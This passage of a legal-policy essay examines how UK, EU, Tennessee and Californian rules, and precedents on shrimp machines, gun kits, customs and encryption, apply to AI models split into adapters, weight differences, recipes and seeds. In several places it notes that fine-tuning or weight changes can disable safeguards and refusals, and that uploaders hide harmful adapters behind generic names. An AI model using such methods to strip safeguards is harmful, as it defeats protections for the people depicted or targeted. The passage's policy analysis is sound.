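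| EU ban on sexual-image systems | AI systems | Purpose, or a lack of reasonable safety measures | Providers and professional users | Compliance due by 2 December 2026 |

The first offence comes from the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April. The government's factsheet on the Act explains that the images were already illegal, but the models offenders had fine-tuned to produce them were not. It mentions one web page that linked to models of 128 named victims. Wang and colleagues put 1,105 of the models they studied in a category for sexual content involving minors, so the problem is not confined to hidden forums.

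The British wording fits products that are distributed in parts. Adapters, weight differences, sparse patches and lists of seeds are all plainly "information in electronic form". The offence also covers things made for "facilitating the creation of" the images, so prosecutors don't have to show that a file works on its own. Possession alone is an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, but people who received a file without asking for it and didn't keep it long have a defence. Written instructions fall under a separate offence on child abuse manuals, which the same Act extends to AI-generated images.

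The offence is broad but limited by purpose. The factsheet says it will not criminalise AI developers, since a general image model is not "made or adapted for" abuse. The offence also makes testing harder, because it would cover a safety researcher who holds a model made or adapted for abuse. The Act lets the government authorise organisations to hold generators for testing, so researchers will depend on that permission.

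The second British offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, concerns intimate images. It carries up to three years in prison and does not cover possession. The prosecution doesn't have to prove what the maker was thinking, because the test is what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances. A maker has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. Nobody yet knows what that requires of a developer who publishes weights. Courts may ask for filtered training data or a careful choice of what to release, since a filter that any user can switch off would be weak evidence of such steps.

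Tennessee's law is broader in one respect, because it protects a person's likeness and voice in general. An adapter that copies a singer's voice can therefore lead to a lawsuit even if nobody uses it for anything sexual. Copyright law has a comparable test for tools "primarily designed" to break copy protection. The Tennessee law's exceptions for news, satire and similar purposes seem to cover uses of a likeness, so it is unclear how they would protect the maker of a tool. For example, some of the models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face copied Vladimir Putin, and somebody might want those for political jokes.

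Tests of purpose work better on adapters than on base models. A base model has thousands of uses, and its main purpose is almost never harmful. An adapter trained on 20 photographs of one face has a single function, and its name usually identifies the person. The test is harder to apply when an adapter copies a face but has no sexual description, and a user combines it with someone else's adult model. The Tennessee law covers the face adapter because the likeness is enough. Under the British intimate-image offence, the outcome would depend on circumstances such as the sample pictures and where the maker posted the adapter.

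The EU's ban came with the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. As Mayer Brown summarises it, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating child sexual abuse material or intimate depictions of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures against this. For a company that runs an image service, the second part is stronger than anything in the British or Tennessee texts, because it applies whatever the company intends. For a separate adapter, the ban is weaker than either text, because it applies only to a "system". The Act's definition of a deployer, or user, also excludes personal, non-professional activity, so the ban on use doesn't apply to somebody who makes such pictures at home for private reasons, which leaves that person to national criminal law.

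Under the British offences, an internet service that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it on finding out. This is fair to a company with millions of files, but it makes generic names useful to uploaders, since the host of a file called "test model" can truthfully say it didn't know. The defence ends once somebody reports the file. The law also covers acts abroad by UK nationals and UK companies, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign archive that ignores reports.

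### Who has to label the output

Labelling duties also apply to outputs, but they depend on the software or the model to add the label. The label can be a visible notice that AI made the picture, a watermark hidden in the picture that a detector can find, or metadata in the image file that records the same information.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. According to Mayer Brown, this duty applies from 2 December 2026. Since August, deployers have also had to disclose deepfakes to the people who see them. In its July guidelines, the Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly, to include realistic pictures of things that merely "could exist".

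Suppose a developer publishes an image model with software that watermarks every picture. A hobbyist trains an adapter for the model and uploads it. A third person loads both into a different program, which adds no watermark, and posts the results. The original developer provided a system that marked its output, and the hobbyist's file generates nothing by itself. The third person is not a deployer unless they did it professionally. That leaves the publisher of the other program, who may be its provider under the Act, since Article 50 also applies to free and open-source systems. If the program is a general tool that runs any model, its developers could reply that the user assembled the system, and the law doesn't clearly settle whether they would be right.

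The label in this example disappeared because it was a separate step in the software, not because of the adapter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that anyone who holds a model's weights can easily disable safeguards outside the model. Uploaders also leave them out. Of the 1,141 complete models that Wang and colleagues surveyed, only 45 included the optional filter for harmful pictures from Hugging Face's image software. A developer can instead train the model to put a watermark in every picture it makes. The watermark would survive a change of program, but further training might weaken it. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and a watermark is probably no exception.

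California deals with modification more directly. Its AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, has applied since August 2026 to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool that detects their own disclosures. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the disclosure working. If the provider learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer adds the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

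This works well between companies that know each other but badly for an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't know most of the people who modify it and can't take the file back. The studies of model licences also showed that the terms usually aren't passed on with the model. The user threshold also exempts nearly every individual who publishes an adapter.

From January 2027 California will therefore put a duty on hosts too. A site that offers the source code or weights of generative systems for download must not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This covers the sites where most modified models are shared, whereas the duties in Article 50 of the AI Act fall only on providers and deployers. European hosts still have to deal with reports of illegal content under the Digital Services Act, but they don't have to check whether a model's output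 is watermarked.

The Californian duty may not cover adapters, because the law defines a generative system by its ability to produce content, and an adapter alone produces none. A court could treat the adapter and its base model as one system, particularly if the host's page links to the base model or runs the two together. Otherwise, a host will have to remove a complete model that adds no disclosure but may keep an adapter that stops its base model from adding one. The legislature could cover adapters by extending the duty to files that modify a generative system. Hosts would then need to test adapters together with their base models, which is practical for the popular ones but expensive for the hundreds of thousands of others.

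## How other fields of law dealt with kits, components and plans

California's rule for hosts may not cover adapters, because an adapter produces nothing on its own. Courts have heard versions of this argument for more than fifty years, in cases about shrimp machines, pistols, aircraft brakes and encryption software. The party that split the product into parts often won, especially where the legislature had not addressed parts.

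### A shrimp machine in three boxes

The Laitram Corporation held American patents on machines that remove the veins from shrimp. The courts barred its competitor Deepsouth from making or selling a similar machine in the United States. Deepsouth kept making the parts there and shipped them in three boxes to customers abroad, who could assemble the 1¾-ton machine in under an hour. Its president told a Brazilian customer that only two parts had to stay apart until the machine arrived. Deepsouth charged the same price as for an assembled machine.

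In *Deepsouth Packing Co. v. Laitram Corp.* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Deepsouth, which supplied parts that its customers assembled abroad. Laitram had patented a new combination of ordinary parts, and the majority reasoned that nobody "makes" such an invention until somebody assembles a working whole. American patents have no force abroad, so the customers' assembly did not infringe, and Deepsouth could not be liable for contributing to an infringement that never happened. The appeals court had warned that this reading invited evasion "as simple as omitting an important screw", which Patently-O's *Exporting Patents* (2022) quotes. The majority answered that only Congress could extend the patent.

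The closest AI equivalent to Deepsouth's shipment is a weight difference, because the sender has done all the difficult work and the recipient finishes with a short mechanical step. Deepsouth also fitted one of its machines with a belt that differed from Laitram's design and packed the patented elements separately, and the evidence showed that many customers would use them. This is closer to an adapter, since a developer could likewise release a model that complies with a rule, along with a small separate file that changes the model.

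Congress responded twelve years later, in 1984, by adding section 271(f) to the Patent Act. Its first rule covers anyone who supplies "all or a substantial portion" of an invention's components from the United States and actively induces somebody to combine them abroad. Its second rule covers anyone who supplies a single component, knowing that it is specially made or adapted for the invention and intending it to be combined abroad. The second rule does not apply if the component is an ordinary article with substantial other uses.

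An adapter fits the second rule closely because its maker trained it for one base model. The base model would be the ordinary article because it has many other uses.

### Master copies and single components

Courts later had to apply Section 271(f) to software. AT&T held a patent on a computer that compresses recorded speech, and a computer with Windows installed could infringe it. Microsoft sent each foreign manufacturer a master copy of Windows, and the manufacturers installed copies of the master on the computers they sold.

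In *Microsoft Corp. v. AT&T Corp.* (2007), the Supreme Court held that Microsoft was not liable for those computers. The majority reasoned that software becomes a component only as a usable copy, and the copies in these computers were made abroad. It compared software in the abstract to a blueprint, which may describe every part of a device but is not itself a part. AT&T argued that copying software is so easy that the extra step should not matter. The majority replied that section 271(f) gives no way to judge when copying is easy and cheap enough for a copy made abroad to count as supplied from the United States. It accepted that this might leave a loophole and left Congress to decide whether to close it.

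The Court suggested that Congress could have written the section to cover "information, instructions, or tools from which those components readily may be generated". That wording fits a seed for a public model well, and it resembles the language that would have settled the status of weight differences under export entry 4E091. It would cover a training recipe only if "readily" could include a run costing millions of dollars. Microsoft's master disk is more like a file of weights, but rules on weights mostly avoid AT&T's problem because the first transfer triggers them.

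A decade later, the courts had to decide how much of a product counts as a "substantial portion". Life Technologies sold genetic testing kits with five components. It made one, an enzyme, in the United States and shipped it to Britain, where it made the other four. The appeals court thought that one sufficiently important component could be a substantial portion. The Supreme Court rejected this without dissent in *Life Technologies Corp. v. Promega Corp* (2017). It held that the phrase refers to quantity, that one component is never enough, and that juries may not weigh importance case by case. It did not settle how many components would be enough.

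Quantity is a poor test for adapters. An adapter may have less than one per cent as many numbers as its base model and still account for every difference between the base model and the modified one. If components are counted, the adapter is one of two. The rule on specially made parts would cover it anyway, so a drafter who copies either half of section 271(f) has good reason to copy both.

### Gun kits and the "readily converted" test

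The American Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to have a licence, keep records and run background checks, and requires manufacturers to put a serial number on each gun. The Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. It also covers the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, even when sold separately.

Some companies sold kits of parts without following these rules, on the theory that a kit is not a firearm. Police forces submitted about 1,600 untraceable home-assembled guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the firearms bureau, ATF, extended its rules to kits and partly finished frames that a buyer can readily complete. Manufacturers and hobbyists challenged the extension before it took effect, arguing that the Act did not cover any kits.

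The challengers to the ATF's rule on gun kits lost by seven votes to two in the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch's opinion concentrates on the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part of a pistol. An ATF tester who had never seen the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. Gorsuch argued that people use the names of manufactured things for unfinished ones when the purpose is obvious, as when a friend calls a flat-pack purchase from IKEA a table. He also compared the kit with starter guns, which the Gun Control Act lists as weapons although an amateur needs up to an hour and a power tool to make one fire bullets. He reasoned that a kit that takes no more time, skill or equipment to turn into a working gun must also count as a weapon.

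The Court decided only that the rule was valid for some kits, and it conceded that a kit can be too incomplete to call a weapon. ATF accepted that the provision does not cover triggers, barrels or magazines sold on their own.

To decide whether a buyer can readily complete a kit, ATF considers the time, ease, expertise and equipment required, and whether the other necessary parts are available. These factors largely describe the resources needed to finish the product. Under the same test, an adapter for Olmo 3 would easily count as readily completed, but a full recipe for the model would not.

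An adapter is more like a single gun barrel than a kit. Under the Gun Control Act, how easily something can be converted matters only if it is already a "weapon", and a barrel alone is not one. Congress avoided this problem for guns by treating one essential part, the frame, as a firearm. The equivalent part of a modified model is the base model, but regulating that defeats the purpose if it is lawful and public.

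A readiness test also covers more as technology improves. In 1968, making a gun at home was too expensive to be practical, but kits and 3D printers changed that without any amendment to the Act. Similarly, the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen about 600-fold since 2019, so a recipe that once fell well outside a "readily completed" test would now meet it. The legislature does not have to rewrite the rule, but a recipe that someone published lawfully could later become a controlled item.

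### Customs and "essential character"

Importers have long had a reason to split products, because the duty on parts may be lower than the duty on the finished article. The international tariff system counters this with Rule 2(a). In the text that Bangladesh Customs publishes, the rule treats an unfinished article as the finished one if it already has the finished article's "essential character", and it also covers unassembled articles. American law normally classifies goods by their condition on arrival, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for customs cases, notes that Rule 2(a) covers articles that arrive unassembled.

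The way a company packs parts can affect how customs law classifies them. In CBP's *HQ 081999* (1990), the US customs service considered engine assemblies and other golf car components that arrived in bulk, not sorted into sets that would each make one car. It did not treat them as unassembled golf cars.

In the Court of International Trade's *Honeywell International, Inc. v. United States* (2025), the importer wanted the part treated as the whole. Honeywell imported curved pieces of fabric cut for the brake discs of particular aircraft. Aircraft parts were duty-free, while fabric articles carried a 7% duty. The court first agreed with Honeywell and then reversed itself, even though the pieces had no other use. After import, a contractor stitches the pieces into a ring and heats it for about four days until the fabric turns into rigid carbon, and months of further treatment follow. The stitched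 ring is roughly the size and shape of a brake disc, but it has none of the strength or heat resistance that makes a brake disc useful.

A distillation dataset is like Honeywell's fabric. Somebody may have made the dataset to produce one particular model, but the recipient still has to transform it by training. A model's weights divided among several files are more like flat-pack furniture, and Rule 2(a) would treat them as a complete model. It would do the same if a developer left out one small layer.

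Whether an adapter has the essential character of the modified model depends on the purpose of the rule. If the rule is about general ability, the adapter lacks it, because nearly all of that ability comes from the base model. If the rule is about one forbidden skill and the adapter supplies that skill, the adapter has the essential character. This vagueness is tolerable in customs law, where a mistake usually costs an importer a few per cent of the price, but it would be much harder to accept in a criminal offence.

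### Tests of purpose: copyright tools and chemicals

Copyright law and arms control have relied more on what a part is for than on how complete it is. Since 1998, the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act has banned the supply of tools for defeating copy protection. It covers any technology, product or service, and any "component, or part thereof", that meets one of three tests:

- its maker "primarily designed" it to defeat the protection
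- it has little other commercial use
- the seller markets it for that purpose

Nobody has to wait for an assembled device.

The leading case concerned DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, for posting it online. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that forbade him to post the program or link to it. The court accepted that computer code is speech, but found that the ban targeted what the program does, which the government may regulate as long as it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

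An adapter built only to strip out a safeguard would fit this ban almost perfectly, while a general base model would fall outside it. Laws on likeness tools make the same distinction. However, the copyright version can leave researchers with a right to do their work but no lawful source for the software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions that let people bypass protection for uses such as security research, but these do not legalise supplying the tools.

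The order also did little to remove DeCSS from circulation. Copies spread across the internet, opponents printed the code on T-shirts, and in 2001 the mathematician Phil Carmody published a prime number that encoded the program. A seed for a modified model also looks like a harmless number, but unlike Carmody's prime, which contained the whole program, it is useless without the base model.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals most thoroughly with weapons that are split into parts. Its drafters knew about binary munitions, which keep two less toxic chemicals apart and mix them on the way to the target, so the Convention counts the elements of a chemical weapon as weapons "together or separately". It also defines a precursor to include a key component of a binary system. Toxic chemicals and precursors are lawful only if they are intended for a permitted purpose and their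 types and quantities fit that purpose.

The rule is enforceable because it covers quantities as well as purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink but is also a precursor of mustard gas. Countries must declare plants that handle more than a tonne of it a year, and inspectors can ask whether a factory's orders match its ink output. Counting copies of a model file would not help in the same way, because one copy is as useful as a thousand. A similar rule for adapters would therefore have to rely on purpose alone, which is much harder to check.

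Such a wide definition can also be applied too broadly. American prosecutors once charged a woman under the statute that implements the Convention because she had spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's doorknob and mailbox, causing a minor burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to read the statute that broadly.

### Recipes, printed code and gun files

A recipe consists of text and source code, so in the United States the main obstacle to controlling it is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon.

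Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method with its source code, and officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that source code is expressive because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It struck down the licensing scheme as applied to his code, largely because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline. The panel stressed that it was not declaring all software to be speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, although people often cite the case as settled law. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

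*Junger v. Daley* (2000), from another appeals court, is a firmer precedent but settled less. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a textbook chapter with the code printed in it, but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. The court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back for a decision under the relaxed export rules.

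In 1997, supporters of PGP, an encryption program written by Phil Zimmermann, used that distinction to export the source code of a new version as printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program. Full model weights are too large to export this way in practice. At 1,000 numbers a page, Olmo 3's 32 billion weights would fill 32 million pages. But the smallest reasoning adapter has 13 numbers, which fit on one line, and a training recipe fits in an ordinary paper.

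The question arose again in 2013, when the group Defense Distributed posted the design of a plastic pistol for 3D printers. By the time the State Department ordered the group to take the design down, users had downloaded it about 100,000 times. In 2016 an appeals court declined to suspend the restriction while the group's lawsuit continued, but it did not decide the free-speech question. Since 2020, export rules have required a licence to post online firearm files that are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

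Rules on publishing gun designs apply the readiness test to information. Anybody may publish a drawing of a gun in a magazine, but not upload a file that a machine can turn into one. By analogy, a weight difference with a script that applies it is ready for a machine to use, while a paper describing a training method is not. AI agents that can rebuild a small model from its training data and an abstract are making this distinction less clear, because the abstract begins to work like a machine-readable file.

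### Whether weights are speech

No court seems to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the answer unclear but thinks any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The argument for protecting weights as speech is that people publish them to share research, and others learn by studying them. Requiring a licence before publication is also a prior restraint, the kind of limit on speech that American courts distrust most. The argument against protection is that the objection about authorship in copyright applies here too, and that nobody reads weights as a programmer reads source code. Weights are closer to object code, and the Bernstein panel did not decide whether object code is protected. The argument against protection seems stronger to the extent that a rule targets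 what the weights do. Even if a court classed weights as speech, *Corley* offers a way to regulate their function.

Under the same reasoning, the parts get different degrees of protection as speech. Recipes have the strongest claim because they are readable text and source code. Adapters and weight differences have about the same claim as full weights. A seed on its own has hardly any, although the paper that explains it is plainly speech. A legislature that wanted to close every route to a finished model would therefore meet the most constitutional resistance over recipes, which also leave the recipient the most work.

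The kind of safeguards Vagle has in mind can be simple. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide by a short, fixed deadline and to bear the burden of going to court, where review had to be prompt. A scheme for licensing weights could easily include all three requirements. The export rules avoided the issue by exempting published weights.

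### Free copying and public base models

What an AI rule covers depends heavily on which of the borrowed wordings it uses. The table assumes a rule on some class of modified models and a base model that anyone may download.

| Borrowed wording | Adapter | Weight difference | Full recipe | Seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembled whole only | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
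| Substantial portion of the components | Probably not covered | Unclear, as it is one part but as large as the model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Specially made component | Covered | Covered | Not covered, as instructions are not a component | Probably not covered |
| Readily converted | Easy to complete, but perhaps not a "model" to begin with | The same | Not covered while training is expensive | The same as an adapter |
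| Essential character | Depends on the rule's aim | Depends on the rule's aim | Not covered | Unlikely |
| Primarily designed for a banned use | Covered if that is its main function | The same | Covered only if written for that use | Covered, but hard to prove |

The older tests would work less well for files than these results suggest, because files differ from machines in ways that the courts did not have to consider. Every Deepsouth customer needed a separate set of boxes and an hour of work, and every buyer of a gun kit has to build a gun. With a file, one person can finish the job for everybody. The PGP volunteers scanned the books once, and from then on anyone could download the program. If one laboratory spent $2.75 million following Olmo 3's recipe and published the result, the cost would average $275 for each of 10,000 users, none of whom would have trained anything. A test based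 on how hard completion is for a typical recipient will therefore exempt some recipes that one capable recipient could complete for everyone. A finished-artifact rule would still cover whoever publishes the finished weights.

Public base models make these precedents even harder to apply to adapters. Laitram's patent covered the finished shrimp machine, and the Gun Control Act covered the finished pistol, so the courts only had to decide how far short of the finished product the rule still applied. An open-weight base model is lawful, the recipient often already has it, and most combinations of it with an adapter are lawful too. The sender will usually supply very little of the whole, so tests based on the sender's share work poorly. Tests of special design and purpose work better because they depend on what the small part is for, but they require evidence of the maker's aims or the adapter's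 behaviour.

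## Rule designs meant to withstand splitting, and what they cost

Tests of purpose and special design suit adapters but do little about recipes, unidentifiable uploaders, or a model that several firms improve in turn. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have produced other designs, and older fields of law suggest more. Nine are worth comparing, and each must handle an adapter, a weight difference, a recipe, and a seed for a change to a public model.

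### Widening a rule to cover parts

The most obvious remedy is a derivative clause, which Google's Gemma terms, the note that BIS added to entry 4E091 and California's vetoed SB 1047 all had. To cover files distributed separately from the model, a regulator could write "any data that, combined with a covered model, produces a modified version of it without further training". This wording covers adapters, weight differences, sparse patches and seeds, whatever arithmetic the recipient uses to combine them with the model, but it leaves out recipes and distilled models.

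A sender could avoid the clause by leaving a few minutes of training to the recipient. It is probably better to accept this gap than to extend the clause to anything that needs only a little more training, say up to 1% of the compute used to train the original model. One pass of a 32-billion-weight model over 4 billion tokens takes less than 0.1% of Olmo 3's training compute, so the extended clause would count an ordinary fine-tuning dataset as a derivative.

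The burden of a derivative clause depends on whether the rule covers published base models. If it exempts them, as 4E091 did, hobbyists lose nothing. If it covers them, everyone who has adapted Llama takes on duties written for Meta, and anyone who wants to publish a modification may need permission first.

Rules that add up compute address a different problem, in which several firms each do part of the training. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe such a rule in a consultation draft of the European Commission's guidelines. A modifier would have taken on systemic-risk duties if its compute, added to the original model's, took the total past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. The final guidelines do not include this rule.

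Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and three unrelated firms each add 1.8 × 10^24. The total passes 10^25 at the third firm. The draft would have made that firm a provider if it had to count all the compute used to make the version it started from. Under the final text, none of the three firms is a provider. The draft would still have missed a chain of modifications to a model that starts above 10^25, because the total has already crossed the threshold. It would also have put every duty on the third firm, though each of the three spent about $4 million. The third firm would have needed compute figures from the developer and the first two firms, and publishers of modified models rarely pass on even a licence text.

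American lawmakers add up only the work of a single developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, has a 10^26 threshold and, like SB 53, counts later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The sponsors' summary, Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), uses the looser phrase "any subsequent substantial modification", which could lead readers to think that the bill covers the three firms, but its text does not.

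Compute totals also miss small changes with large effects. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques for improving a model after its original training. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A compute threshold low enough to catch an adapter made this way would also catch ordinary customisation.

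A completion test measures how much work the recipient must still do to produce the model, however the sender packaged it. Gun law has a similar test, which covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire. An AI rule could cover, for example, any file or instructions from which someone could produce a regulated model with less than $10,000 of computation. Adapters, weight differences and seeds for a public base model would easily meet that test. If the rule regulated models like Puro-2B and OLMoE, it would also cover the recipe for Puro-2B, which costs $6,900 to run, but not the one for OLMoE, which costs $200,000. If costs keep falling 2.5-fold a year, as the cost of matching GPT-2 has, the rule would cover OLMoE's recipe too in a little over three years.

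Of the nine designs, the completion test does the most harm to open research, because lawful publications could become controlled in this way. One well-funded recipient could also still finish a more expensive recipe for everybody. Limiting the test to files that contain or encode learned numbers would exempt recipes and remove most of the harm to research.

A purpose test burdens ordinary developers the least. Under the British offences on image generators and Tennessee's likeness law, the form in which a tool is distributed hardly matters, and a small firm doesn't have to count compute or file forms. People avoid such laws by hiding what a file is for, as uploaders did when they gave face adapters generic names. Researchers who make a harmful modification to study it need an exemption.

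Purpose tests work best for things that are nearly always wrong. An adapter that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and its maker can truthfully say that it is for defenders. A drafter could instead base the rule on function, which testers would measure by attaching the adapter to its base model and running the two together. This avoids arguments about motives, but somebody has to pay for the tests, and they can't be run on a recipe alone because it contains no model.

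### Duties on whoever modifies a model

Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with modification: regulate the modifiers, require the original developer to guard against it, or add no new regulation and rely on guidance and existing liability law. They define a modifier broadly, as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes another actor's foundation model, including by building software around it. Microsoft's service alone had more than 1,000 organisations customising OpenAI models in early 2023 and more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

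Williams and colleagues list duties for modifiers that range from registration and updated documentation to safety testing, new safeguards and incident reports. Their main argument for direct duties is that a regulator could act against the person who raised the risk without waiting for the original developer. Registration alone would let officials identify the modifiers. But a large and varied group would have to comply, and the burden would fall hardest on start-ups. Some modifiers would ignore the rules because they doubted anyone would check, and others would lack the information about the base model needed for a proper risk assessment.

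Their proposed compromise is a test with three questions:

- Does the regime already cover the original model? If it doesn't, the modifier has no duties.
- Did the modifier significantly alter the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, duties apply.
- If not, did the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk? Examples are a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks in a high-risk field, or a large amount of compute.

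A modifier who meets the test would register and then show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that new measures had dealt with it. Williams and colleagues think this combination of specific and general criteria would be relatively hard to game. That seems right for a company that removes safeguards and sells the result, because splitting the result into a base model and an adapter would not help it avoid the rule. But the rule may not cover someone who sends a recipe, since that person has not modified a model. When a recipient attaches someone else's adapter, the recipient has modified a model, so the duty could fall on the recipient, the adapter's maker or both.

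They accept that a less advanced model could become unacceptably risky after heavy improvement, but their first question also exempts whoever improved it. They want to reinforce an existing regime without extending it to unregulated models, and a wider first question would cover nearly everyone who modifies a model. The word "knowingly" creates another gap, because research they cite found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident. Their third question covers a careless modifier only if something should have warned that person.

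They recommend voluntary guidance now, duties on original developers when regulation arrives, and duties on modifiers only if harm continues. They would wait partly because they found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". The later surveys of image adapters weaken that argument in the case of sexual images of real people, but not in the case of weapons or cyberattacks.

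Hacker and Holweg would act sooner, citing a gap in the AI Act. Suppose an organisation makes a chatbot by fine-tuning a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The original provider did not make the change, the organisation used too little compute to become a provider, and a chatbot is not one of the Act's high-risk systems, so nobody has to assess or reduce the new risk.

They consider two simple answers before giving their own. A regulator could treat every fine-tuning run as substantial unless tests show that the risks haven't changed. This fits the Act's logic, but many small firms could not afford the tests. The regulator could instead rely on the Commission's one-third compute rule, which is clear and cheap but exempts even very expensive changes to a large model.

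Their own test keeps the one-third rule and adds a "consequence scan", a structured review of who could be harmed and how badly. A modifier becomes a provider if it fails either. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect.

| Modification | Result under their test |
| --- | --- |
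| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Normally no provider duties |
| Fine-tuning on news reports that name people, which may lead the model to make false accusations | Provider, however little compute it took |
| Changing weights to disable refusals | Provider |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Usually a provider |
| Connecting an unchanged model to a company archive | Normally no provider duties |
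| Connecting it to a nuclear agency's documents | Possibly a provider |
| Distillation | Provider of a new model, with all the duties |

The result would also affect who pays for harm. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want a modifier to become provider and manufacturer at the same moment. To soften this, they suggest lighter duties than new providers have now. A substantial modification would need a proportionate risk evaluation, while a minor one would need only an internal review and some documentation. Small firms could use templates but would remain liable for damage.

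One objection to this test is that its legal basis is an analogy with an article about high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the analogy holds. Another is that modifiers run the scan that determines whether they have duties. Hacker and Holweg also write that firms "will – and should –" arrange their affairs to avoid becoming providers. They would presumably reply by pointing to liability, since a firm that overlooked an obvious risk could later be sued for damages. That risk matters to a company with assets but not to an anonymous uploader.

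A scan of the training data can also miss unexpected effects. Hacker and Holweg cite evidence that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, but they don't require full tests of every modification, so their test can miss some of these changes. If each firm in a chain compares its model only with the previous version, several small changes may each look harmless even if they add up to a large one. Hacker and Holweg's proposed voluntary repository of original models would help because a regulator could compare the last version with the first.

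For adapters, weight differences and seeds, the test works better than a compute rule because it depends on the effect of the change. It would not cover a recipe until somebody used it. Its main drawback is that everyone who modifies a model, including a chemistry teacher who uploads an AI tutor, would have to do a review, and most would probably never hear of this duty.

### Duties on the original developer to foresee modification

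A few large developers are much easier to supervise than thousands of modifiers. Williams and colleagues suggest a regulator could require original developers to test how their models behave after modification and to leave a safety margin for it. If customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer could also vet those customers, watch for prohibited data and block runs above some limit, such as 10% of the original training compute. Several companies already do some of this.

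The form of the later change hardly matters under this design, because a developer that assumes somebody will fine-tune its model against its wishes has allowed for the adapter, the weight difference and the seed together. The rule doesn't have to define any of them. But Williams and colleagues point out that if the duty covers only the parent company, a developer could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune a model on data that the parent may not use. The remedy is to count affiliates as one developer.

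A developer loses nearly all control over an open-weight model once it is published, so the assessment before release matters most. The FRONTIER Act reflects this by listing enabling a new fine-tuning capability and releasing weights as examples of a "substantial modification", if they call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. By contrast, MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the federal government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, even though a later review cannot help with them.

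Strict duties here lead to fewer open releases. A developer who must answer for every possible modification may forbid all modification or keep the weights private, and researchers and small firms would lose the most. Williams and colleagues also warn that monitoring customers' fine-tuning could mean storing their data for long periods.

Governments can also misuse control before release. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* criticises the 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models as improvised and nationalistic, and notes that most of the best Chinese models are open-weight and only months behind. Holding back an American release therefore gains little time, though this argument weakens the further a model is ahead of what is already public.

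### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would base regulation on the company, offer sample wording that defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

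Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that compute is a poor proxy for risk, citing o1-mini as an example. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) made a similar argument when reports suggested that developers were struggling to improve models through ever larger training runs. Compute is also becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient architecture, which the developer then uses to train a strong model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model is covered because of the old one, and then whether models built on the new model's discoveries are covered too.

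A trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities would avoid the counting, but a developer could then stay outside the rules by not looking for those capabilities. A spending trigger doesn't give developers that reason to avoid looking.

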